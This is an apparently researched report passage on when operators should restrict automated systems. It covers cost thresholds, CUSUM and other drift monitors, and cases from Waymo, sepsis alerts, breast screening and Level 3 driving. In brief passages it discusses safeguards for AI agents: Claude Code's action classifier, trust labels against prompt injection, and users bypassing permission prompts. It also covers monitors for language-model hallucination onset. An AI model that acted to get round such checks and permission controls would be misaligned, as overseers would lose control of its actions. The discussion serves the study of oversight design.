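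A change in the data doesn't show how much the system's performance has dropped. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, add that the same change can come from the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the data. A hospital model might receive higher blood-test values because patients are sicker or because a laboratory has switched units. Their method reproduces both kinds of change on older data with known outcomes, then estimates the model's current performance and how much repairing the data would improve it. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates. The cause matters when deciding whether to restrict the model, because a units error is better handled by repairing the data than by limiting which patients the model may assess.

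### When a restriction is worth its cost

Comparing expected costs gives a threshold for acting. Let *p* be the chance that conditions are unsafe, *L* the expected harm if they are, *e* the share of that harm the restriction prevents, and *c* the user cost. Without the restriction, the expected cost is *pL*. With it, the expected cost is *p*(1 − *e*)*L* + *c*. The restriction is cheaper when

p × e × L > c

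Suppose that an hour without service costs users 2,000, in dollars or any other unit, and that an unsafe hour causes 400,000 of harm on average. If the restriction prevents 80% of the harm, the operator should restrict whenever *p* exceeds

2,000 / (0.8 × 400,000) = 0.625%

Now suppose that 1 hour in 1,000 is unsafe. A weather alert is in force during 90% of unsafe hours and 5% of safe ones. During an alert, the chance of danger is

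(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.8%

This is nearly three times the threshold, so the operator should restrict, even though about 98% of the restricted hours will be safe. In 10,000 hours, the alert covers nine of the ten unsafe hours and about 500 safe ones. Restricting during every alert costs users about 1 million and prevents about 2.9 million of harm. A rider who remembers only the dry days when no car was available could easily conclude that the operator is far too cautious.

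The same alert may not justify a restriction in another city. If only 1 hour in 10,000 is unsafe there, the chance of danger during an alert falls to about 0.18%, and the operator should keep the system running. A company that copies one city's rule to another therefore needs to know how often each city floods and how good the alerts are.

A late restriction also prevents less harm. If cars are already in the flooded streets when service stops, *e* might fall from 0.8 to 0.2, which raises the threshold to 2.5%. Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if *p* becomes clearer faster than *e* falls. In the alert example, every hour that staff spend deciding costs about 3,700 more in expectation than restricting at once. This is a good reason to let software start a restriction that a person can review afterwards.

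An operator can also use the rule to judge the runway monitors, which together wrongly rejected about 3.2 images for every error they stopped. If every rejection does the same harm, the monitors are worth using when an undetected error does more than about 4.2 times as much harm as a rejected image. The harm could easily be greater than that if an aircraft follows a wrong runway position.

Estimating *p* is usually the hardest part. The cost rule needs only an average estimate, such as the one Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's parking car calculates for its detector. If there is time, the operator can use the uncertainty of that estimate to help decide whether to look for more information first.

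*L* and *c* are partly value judgements, since they involve injuries, lost time and missed appointments. These losses also fall on different people, as when a freeway restriction protects road workers but inconveniences riders. A company that counts only its own legal liability and lost fares will set a different threshold from a regulator that counts everyone's losses. The harm to users should also include the danger of whatever they do instead, because someone who can't get a robotaxi in a storm may drive.

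### Detecting a rise in errors

When no alert or forecast is available, an operator can watch the system's results to check whether mistakes have become more common. But errors can come in runs by chance. *CUSUM*, the running total that could monitor breast-screening recalls, deals with this by adding up evidence case by case.

Flynn and Yoo (2019), in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, set out the standard version. Let *f*₀(*x*) be the probability of result *x* before the change and *f*₁(*x*) its probability afterwards. The total starts at 0, and after each case *n* it becomes

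S_n = max(0, S_(n−1) + ln(f₁(x_n) / f₀(x_n)))

The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a level *h*. The reset to zero stops a long good period from building up credit that would hide a later problem.

Suppose the error rate rises from 2% to 6%. Each error adds ln(0.06/0.02), or about 1.10, to the total. Each correct result subtracts about 0.042, so it takes 26 or 27 correct results to cancel one error. Before the change, the correct results usually win and the total stays near zero. Afterwards, it rises on average by

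D = 0.06 × ln(0.06/0.02) + 0.94 × ln(0.94/0.98) ≈ 0.0267

per case. If nothing changes, false alarms occur on average at most about once in *e*^*h* cases, where *e* is here the mathematical constant 2.718. Setting *h* to 9.21 makes that once in 10,000 cases. The delay after a real change is about

h / D = 9.21 / 0.0267 ≈ 344 cases

Flynn and Yoo's upper bound adds a correction, here about 101 cases, so the worst-case average delay is at most about 446 cases. Over 344 cases at the higher error rate, the system makes about 21 errors, 14 more than it would have made at the earlier rate.

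Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by only about 86 cases. The size of the change in error rate affects the delay much more. With the same *h*, a monitor tuned to a rise from 2% to 4% needs about 1,160 cases, because the two rates are harder to tell apart.

No other method can do much better with the same information. By a classical result, the delay can't fall much below ln(γ)/*D* when γ, the average number of cases between false alarms, is large. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied this result to a language model that starts to make things up partway through an answer. With one false alarm per 100 tokens (short pieces of text), the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught the start of fewer than a third of the false passages, and took 11 to 13 tokens when they did. Most of the gap in delay arose because the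 detectors' scores used less than a quarter of the information in the measurements. A calculated delay such as 344 cases is therefore a best case for an operator that knows both error rates.

The outcomes of the 344 cases must also be known. If a hospital reviews one patient record in ten, the delay becomes about 3,440 patients. The formula assumes that errors are independent, so an operator should count several Waymo cars entering the same closure as one error, or raise *h* to allow for clusters.

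### Harmful and harmless drift

Outcomes often arrive late, so operators tend to monitor inputs instead, which leads to alarms about harmless changes. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 are meant to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, or to work with few or no outcomes.

*WATCH* (2025), by Prinster, Han and colleagues, treats monitoring as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the system's errors no longer follow the expected pattern. If they still do, no strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 100 units is at most 1 in 100. Setting the alarm at 100 units therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 1 in 100, however long the monitor runs.

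To avoid alarms about harmless changes, WATCH reweights old cases to match the new mix of inputs and raises an alarm only if the new results still don't fit. A second monitor watches the inputs alone. If both monitors detect a change, the inputs have probably moved too far for reweighting to help. If only the main monitor detects one, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model, which needs no alarm when it sees a few more young adults but does need one when a new microbe appears that is especially severe in children.

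In a test on medical spending data, the mix of people changed but the predictions remained reliable. WATCH raised no needless alarms, but a version without reweighting did. On three datasets with a harmful change, WATCH needed an average of 116 to 190 cases to detect it. A method that tracked failed predictions directly needed 537 to 803 under the same limit on false alarms. The advantage was smaller under a looser limit and disappeared on one dataset. WATCH also needs the true outcome of each case, which a hospital may not have for days or weeks.

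Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true outcomes with many that another model has guessed. In its simplest form, their estimate is

error rate ≈ A + (B − C)

*A* is the error rate that the guesses give for the unchecked cases. *B* is the true error rate on the checked cases, and *C* is the rate that the guesses give for those same cases. If *A* is 8%, *B* is 10% and *C* is 7%, the estimate is 8% + 10% − 7% = 11%. The checked cases correct the guesses, so the limit on false alarms holds even if the guessing model is poor.

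In their image test, one checked and 15 unchecked cases arrived at each step. The average error rate passed its limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for checked cases alone, and a method that used no true outcomes never raised one. These delays are long for tests that allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. One reason is that the method averages errors since monitoring began, so earlier good results offset a recent rise in errors. If a system has a 2% error rate for 1,000 steps and then a 10% rate, the average takes another 333 steps to reach 4%. An operator that wants a fast trigger should use CUSUM or restart the average regularly.

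*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a monitoring method that needs no outcome data once the model is in use. D3M creates many variants of a model by sampling its last layer. It measures how often the variant that differs most disagrees with the original, first on familiar data and then on new data, and raises an alarm if disagreement on the new data is unusually high. The researchers tested it on a hospital model that predicts death within 14 days. The model had learned from records before 2018, and its accuracy barely fell in later years. D3M rarely raised a false alarm over that period. It did detect the change when the researchers deliberately widened the patients' age range beyond 18 to 52, which made the model clearly worse.

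On three benchmarks where models were known to do worse, D3M detected the decline in 38%, 40% and 89% of trials with ten new cases, and in 69%, 74% and 99% with fifty. Results on the heart-disease benchmark varied widely between runs. The guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data changed. All the variants learned from the same old data, so they can agree and still be wrong. If a new disease changed what a fever means but left the recorded temperatures looking ordinary, the variants might not disagree more often. Zhang and colleagues similarly object that guarantees made without true outcomes rest on assumptions that are hard to check.

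A detector can also raise an alarm when a change is an improvement. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, monitored clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe, a program that writes up patients' visits. Their monitors continually update an estimate of what has changed, and one version uses a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the text. They needed as few as 30 older examples to control false alarms. Around a known update in a rheumatology department, these monitors detected the change faster than monitors with a fixed measure. But many of the doctors said the update had improved the notes, so suspending the scribe would have taken away a better tool. The proposed questions helped by showing that doctors had less unnecessary text to remove after the update.

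All these methods need a period of acceptable performance for comparison. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a case without one, in which language models' performance began to decline at the first turn of a conversation. With thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 5%, the best detector in one study caught 6.7% of changes. In another, one measure mostly failed to meet the false-alarm target, and the others caught at most 11% of changes. One monitor couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first planned change came at turn 34. For conversations like these, a fixed limit on length may protect users better than a detector.

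*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) criticises recent detection methods, including those behind WATCH and D3M, for not connecting an alarm to an operational response. The cost rule can make that connection. Suppose a model has deteriorated in 1 in every 100 batches of cases, and a detector catches 69% of bad batches but also flags 10% of good ones. An alarm then has about a 6.5% chance of being correct. That easily justifies asking someone to review a sample of cases. It justifies switching off the model only if the harm this is expected to prevent when the problem is real is more than about 15 times the user cost.

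### When to lift a restriction

Lifting a restriction needs stronger evidence than deciding not to impose one, even though the system runs freely in both cases, because the earlier failure makes a defect more likely. Suppose a system with a clean record has a 2% chance of a serious defect, and an incident raises that to 50%. A sound system always passes a certain test, and a defective one passes it 10% of the time. After a pass, the chance of a defect is about 0.2% with a clean record but 9% after an incident. To reduce the 9% to 0.2%, the operator needs a test that a defective system would pass only about once in 490 attempts.

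Xie (2026) writes in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that an alarm may lead an operator to suspend a feature, and that if the system has really changed, statistical guarantees based on its old behaviour may no longer hold. The operator may have to rebuild them from new data before relying on them again.

A correct result is also weaker evidence than an error. To check whether an error rate has returned from 6% to 2%, an operator can run CUSUM in reverse, so that each correct result adds about 0.042 and each error subtracts 1.10. With the same level of 9.21, confirming the recovery takes about 488 cases on average, compared with 344 to detect the rise. Even with no errors, it would take 221 cases.

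Those results have to come from the restricted conditions, for example from freeway tests with specialists on board or from sepsis scores saved without alerts.

A restriction for bad weather is easier to lift because the operator can see the rain stop. The usual problem is a reading that hovers around the threshold, so the restriction keeps switching on and off. Each switch disrupts the service, as staff recall cars and riders lose trips they have just booked. Using two thresholds reduces the switching. The operator starts the restriction when the chance of danger rises above an upper threshold and lifts it only when the chance falls below a lower one. The table applies this method to eight hours of invented data, with the upper threshold taken from the cost rule.

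| Hour | Chance of danger | One threshold: 0.625% | Two thresholds: 0.625% and 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | Open | Open |
| 2 | 0.7% | Restricted | Restricted |
| 3 | 0.6% | Open | Restricted |
| 4 | 0.7% | Restricted | Restricted |
| 5 | 0.5% | Open | Restricted |
| 6 | 0.6% | Open | Restricted |
| 7 | 0.4% | Open | Restricted |
| 8 | 0.2% | Open | Open |

The second threshold cuts the number of switches from four to two, but keeps the service restricted for four more hours. By the earlier figures for cost and harm, those hours cost users 8,000 and prevent 6,720 of expected harm, a net loss of 1,280. The second threshold is therefore worthwhile here if each of the two avoided switches would have cost more than 640.

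A wider gap prevents more switching but prolongs the restriction. If the lower threshold is too low, the restriction may never end. In the weather example, the chance of danger is still about 0.01% when no alert is in force, so an operator that waited for it to fall to 0.005% would never lift the restriction.

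## Deciding how much to restrict: fine limits, coarse limits and the cost to users

On 21 May 2026 Waymo announced two restrictions of very different size, TTNews reported. It had halted all service in four cities, including Houston, because of flooding. In four others, including Phoenix, it had stopped using freeways because of construction zones, but riders could still take slower trips on ordinary streets.

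### From one email recipient to a whole company

The table ranks the restrictions in the earlier cases roughly by how much of the operator's service each one stops.

| Restriction | What it stops | Can the operator locate the hazard? | Can the system keep to the boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust labels in FIDES | One argument of a tool call, such as an email's recipient | Yes, from the source of the text | Yes |
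| Claude Code's auto mode | One action | Usually, from the action itself | Yes, if the classifier catches it |
| Tesla's handover in poor visibility | One car's automation, for part of a trip | Not reliably, because fog also affects the monitor | Only if the driver takes over in time |
| Breast-screening list (proposed) | AI reading of images from one machine | Yes, from the image record | Yes |
| Waymo's April flood limits | Certain faster roads in heavy rain | Partly | Yes |
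| Freeway bans | A whole class of road | Only to the class of road | Yes, using a map |
| Waymo's flood pauses | A city or region | Only to the region | Yes, once cars are off the road |
| Michigan's sepsis pause | Alerts for every patient in the hospital | No, because COVID-19 tests were slow | By ward, but not reliably by patient |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | No, because other runs might have shared the gap | Yes |

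A computer can identify affected emails by the sender's address, and affected mammograms by the software version of the machine that took them, so a limit can apply to those items alone. Floodwater has no such label, so a limit may have to cover a wider area. In April Waymo closed selected roads to its cars and, late in the month, paused service in all of San Antonio. It paused service in four more cities in May, after a street in Atlanta flooded before any alert was issued.

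Knowing where a hazard is doesn't help if the system can't avoid it. Waymo's cars drove past closure signs into planned work in Phoenix, even though road crews knew where their cones were. The California DMV therefore drew its boundary around freeways, which a car can find on a map.

Agents are easier to restrict finely because ordinary software runs every tool call and can refuse it. Surapani and colleagues want permission decided for each call as it is made, instead of broad trust granted in advance. They rely on *complete mediation*, an old security principle that a system should check every attempted access when it happens. The drawback is that an operator needs a policy for every tool it installs. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Progent reduces this work by having a language model write the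 policies.

A fine restriction also needs evidence that the parts left open are safe. In Scotland, separate recall rates for each X-ray machine showed that the AI's behaviour had changed only on machines with the new software. OpenAI had no such evidence about its other training runs in September, because those runs might have relied on the same faulty network controls. During the San Francisco power cut, the dark traffic lights were in one part of the city, but all the cars depended on the same remote staff. Closing one part of a service may not remove a fault in something the whole service shares.

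### Ten monitors or one

Collecting separate evidence for each part takes longer because each part has fewer cases. In the earlier CUSUM example, a monitor needs about 344 cases to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 6%. If the system serves ten hospital wards of equal size, the operator can run one monitor per ward or one pooled monitor for the whole hospital.

If one ward's error rate rises to 6%, its own monitor needs about 344 of that ward's cases. The hospital handles 3,440 cases in that time. The error rate for the whole hospital rises only to

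(9 × 2% + 6%) / 10 = 2.4%

A pooled monitor tuned to this small rise gains very little evidence from each case:

D = 0.024 × ln(0.024/0.02) + 0.976 × ln(0.976/0.98) ≈ 0.000384

At the same alarm level of 9.21, it needs about 24,000 cases to raise an alarm. By then the system has made about 96 extra errors in the affected ward, compared with 14 if the ward has its own monitor.

If all ten wards worsen together, a pooled monitor tuned to that change needs only 344 cases in total. The separate monitors still need about 344 cases each, though one of the ten will probably raise an alarm sooner by chance.

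| Cases across the hospital before an alarm | One monitor per ward | One pooled monitor |
|---|---|---|
| One ward worsens | 3,440 | 24,000 |
| All ten wards worsen | Up to 3,440 | 344 |

The comparison is fair on false alarms. Each ward's monitor raises a false alarm on at most about one in 10,000 of its own cases, so the ten together raise one on about one in 10,000 cases across the hospital, the same rate as the pooled monitor.

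Fine monitoring therefore works better when drift is local, and pooled monitoring when it is general. The Scottish software update caused local drift because the machines received it at different times. COVID-19 caused general drift because it reached all 24 hospitals in the alert study within weeks. A fault in Waymo's driving software would also be general, since every car runs the same program, so the company should pool its freeway incidents across cities.

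An operator that doesn't know which kind of drift to expect can run both kinds of monitor. Raising the alarm level from 9.21 to 9.90 keeps the combined number of false alarms about the same, but delays the pooled monitor by about 26 cases and the ward monitors by about 260 cases across the hospital. The operator shouldn't rely only on a pooled monitor tuned to a rise to 6%. That monitor would hardly ever detect a problem in a single ward, because at the resulting pooled error rate of 2.4%, correct results still outweigh errors in its running total.

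Very small groups remain difficult to monitor separately. If a group supplies 1% of the cases, its own monitor detects the same rise only after 34,400 cases overall. Groups this small are often the ones at issue in the fairness objection to limiting breast-screening AI.

### What users lose

Researchers can measure what users lose to a restriction most exactly with agents, because they can run the same tasks with and without it. On AgentDojo, trust labels cut the share of tasks completed from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%.

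Robotaxi companies publish much less. On 18 November, Waymo's Bay Area service stopped at about 11 a.m. and was still closed at 3 p.m., according to The Machine Record. It returned the next day, but Waymo gave no count of lost trips. A rough estimate for the May floods assumes that Waymo's 500,000 weekly trips were spread evenly over its 11 cities. Each city would then have had about 6,500 trips a day, and the four new pauses would have cancelled about 26,000 a day. The real number was probably lower, because Waymo's older and larger markets stayed open.

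Restrictions can also accumulate. The San Francisco Focal pointed out that the November storm pause came a day after the state announced its freeway ban. Someone who commuted from the Peninsula by Waymo learned on Tuesday that the fast freeway route was closed and had no service on Wednesday.

Delays are just as uneven. By the earlier estimate, avoiding freeways lengthens a trip from San Francisco to San Jose from 50 minutes to two hours but barely changes a trip across San Francisco. The average delay over all trips would make the freeway ban look trivial, even though the ban makes the service useless for some riders.

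In breast screening, restricting the AI makes more work for staff. In the earlier example, removing one of five machines from the approved list adds three hours of reading a week, and removing all five adds 15. Women who attend may notice nothing unless the service lacks the staff to do the extra reading and their results come late.

How much users lose also depends on how easily they can find an alternative. In Atlanta and Austin, riders book Waymo cars through the Uber app, according to TTNews, so during a pause they could request a human driver in the same app. Riders in Dallas and Houston used Waymo's own app and had to look elsewhere. An operator can reduce the loss to users by arranging an alternative in advance.

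### Whether the substitute is safer

A restriction prevents the harm the system would have done, but people may do something else that is also dangerous. Let *a* be the expected harm of a robotaxi trip in the conditions concerned and *b* the expected harm of the same trip in a human-driven car. Let *q* be the share of riders who switch to a human-driven car. If the others stay at home or take a train, and that adds no harm, a pause reduces harm overall when

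a > q × b

If half the riders switch to human-driven cars, the pause reduces harm as long as a robotaxi is more than half as dangerous as a human-driven car. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is right, a pause on an ordinary day would add serious crashes if more than about 5% of riders switched.

During a flood, *a* is much higher, but *b* rises too, because people also drive into floodwater. Waymo's average record comes mostly from ordinary days, so it doesn't show which is larger during a flood.

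Timing affects *q*. Waymo paused its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, but the tides were due to peak on Tuesday and Wednesday, according to ABC News. The mayor was telling residents to do their errands and holiday travel on Monday. Many riders who followed that advice probably went by car, on roads that were still mostly dry, so the case for the pause was much weaker on the first day than after the storm arrived, when people had reason to stay at home.

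Without sepsis alerts, staff on Michigan's wards relied on their own observation. Before doctors suspected sepsis, the original Epic model detected it at about the rate of random checks, so a ward without the alerts was probably no more dangerous and may even have been safer. The model flagged about 153 patients a week in the earlier validation. If each check took ten minutes, switching off the alerts gave nurses about 25 more hours a week for other patients.

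By contrast, when Epic's second version caught a case at Michigan, it typically did so hours before doctors showed any suspicion. A ward that lost those alerts would probably treat some patients later, unless staff were too overloaded to respond to them.

People affected by a restriction choose what to use instead, and they may choose something worse than the operator had in mind. Anthropic's permission prompts were meant to keep a person in control of Claude Code, but users grew tired of approving requests, which weakened that control. Many chose to bypass permissions, replacing a heavily restricted agent with one that had almost no checks.

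### Drive Pilot and the market for a very narrow domain

People may also stop paying for a system they can seldom use. An example is Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a motorway system that Germany approved in 2021. It is a Level 3 system, so the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver may look away, but must take over when the car signals.

Those conditions were strict. The first German approval allowed speeds up to 60 km/h (DW, *Germany green lights Mercedes-Benz's hands-free design*). California's permit covered highways in daylight at up to 40 mph and excluded construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads (California DMV, 2023). A later version in Germany checked that the car was in the right-hand lane with a vehicle ahead to follow, and that the temperature was above 4 °C (TÜV Rheinland, *Mercedes-Benz receives approval for highly automated driving up to 95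 km/h*).

Most of these were fixed limits, but to the driver the system seemed to keep switching off. Conditions that seem mild individually can be very restrictive together. If six independent conditions each hold 80% of the time, all six hold only 0.8⁶, or about 26%, of the time. If each one fails once an hour on average, the driver has to take over about every ten minutes, which is too often to watch most films without interruption.

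Few Americans bought Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which required a subscription of $2,500 a year. State records showed 65 equipped cars on offer in California in April 2024 and one sold, according to Jones (2024), in *Mercedes becomes the first automaker to sell autonomous cars in the U.S*. Mercedes-Benz USA's *DRIVE PILOT Software Update* (2025) covered 114 cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years, which suggests a tiny market, though it isn't a sales figure.

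Mercedes tried to widen the range of conditions in which Drive Pilot could operate. The 2025 update made it available in some construction zones. In Germany, the company had already won approval for 95 km/h, under certain conditions, on the whole 13,191 km motorway network (Mercedes-Benz, *Approved*, 2024).

Despite Drive Pilot's wider limits, Mercedes paused the system in January 2026 and left it off the new S-Class, its large luxury saloon. A spokesman said the company did not want to offer a system without much benefit for customers (Dnistran, *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*). In November the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said the system had been of very limited use at launch. Mercedes now plans to improve its Level 2 systems, which the driver must supervise, and then go straight to Level 4, probably after 2030 (IT之家, *奔驰承认L3自动驾驶推进得“太超前”*,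 2026).

BMW is also dropping its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series, and Stellantis shelved its own in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). S&P Global blames narrow domains and frequent deactivation, but also expensive sensors and the manufacturer's legal liability while the car is driving itself. WardsAuto adds the difficulty of certifying such a system state by state in the US. The narrow domain alone therefore doesn't explain the failure. Price was probably a smaller obstacle for buyers, though. Drive Pilot cost from €5,950 in Germany, and the S-Class cost at least €126,830 when the system was approved, so most people who could afford the car could have afforded the option if they had found it useful.

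Waymo's domain is also narrow, but the company was selling more than 500,000 trips a week in May. Its riders get a complete trip within the service area, whereas a Drive Pilot owner had to drive to the motorway, wait for a traffic jam and take over again when it cleared. A product with a narrow domain seems to survive commercially if people can finish a whole task inside that domain.

Mercedes is replacing Drive Pilot with systems that work in wider domains but make the driver responsible. One handles city streets under supervision. Another will work hands-free on approved US highways at up to 85 mph from spring 2027, according to DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*. The substitute test applies here too. Drive Pilot was built to drive slowly without supervision, while the highway system depends on the driver to notice its mistakes at more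 than twice the speed. Federal investigators are examining how this reliance on the driver failed in Teslas. Mercedes's city system has radar as well as cameras, so it may not share the weakness of a camera-only monitor, but a distracted driver is still a danger in either car.

### Whether cost makes operators act later

If restrictions lose customers, operators have a reason to loosen the triggers that start them. The cost rule shows how this can happen without anyone behaving recklessly. In the earlier example, a restriction cost users 2,000 an hour and prevented 80% of an expected harm of 400,000, so it was worthwhile above a 0.625% chance of danger. Suppose the company itself would lose 1,000 an hour in fares but pay for only 50,000 of the harm. Its own threshold is

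1,000 / (0.8 × 50,000) = 2.5%

During the weather alert in that example, the chance of danger was about 1.8%. The company would keep driving, although stopping would be better when everyone's losses are counted.

Claude Code gives the clearest support for this argument. Anthropic accepted that its checks would miss more overeager actions so that they would wrongly block far fewer actions, and it later allowed unattended runs to continue after repeated blocks. Fewer interruptions also help safety, because annoyed users bypass the checks altogether. Tesla's removal of the chime from its visibility warning fits the same pattern, but the company hasn't made its reason public.

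Against this, a restriction that costs little is easier to impose early. Suppose that closing only low-lying roads costs users 200 an hour and prevents 40% of the harm. It is worthwhile above

200 / (0.4 × 400,000) = 0.125%

An operator with this option can act at a fifth of the danger needed to justify closing the city. Closing the city becomes the better choice when the extra harm it prevents exceeds its extra cost of 1,800:

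p × (0.8 − 0.4) × 400,000 > 1,800, which gives p > 1.125%

The operator should therefore close the low roads when the danger is between 0.125% and 1.125%, and the whole city above that.

Waymo's record partly supports this. The company imposed its first flood limits on the day of the San Antonio accident and its May freeway limits within a day of the Bay Area incidents, and in both cases most of its service could continue. In the power cut, by contrast, it didn't suspend rides until almost an hour after the surge in requests, and on 18 November it closed its Bay Area service only after cars were stuck. But the quick flood limits failed in Atlanta a month later, so a precise restriction can be imposed early, with little disruption to users, and still not protect people because it misses the hazard.

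Companies have also imposed some broad restrictions early or despite a serious disadvantage to themselves. Waymo suspended service in the Bay Area because of a forecast, five days after its cars had blocked flooded streets, and OpenAI accepted a competitive disadvantage when it paused work on its best models. Both companies had recently had a failure, which may have made them worry more about another one than about the losses from stopping. Pressure to loosen a trigger is likely to grow after months without a failure, when customers notice the lost service and nobody sees the accidents that the restriction prevented. Outsiders could check whether a company had loosened a trigger only if they knew the thresholds, and neither Waymo's weather thresholds nor those of Tesla's visibility monitor are public.
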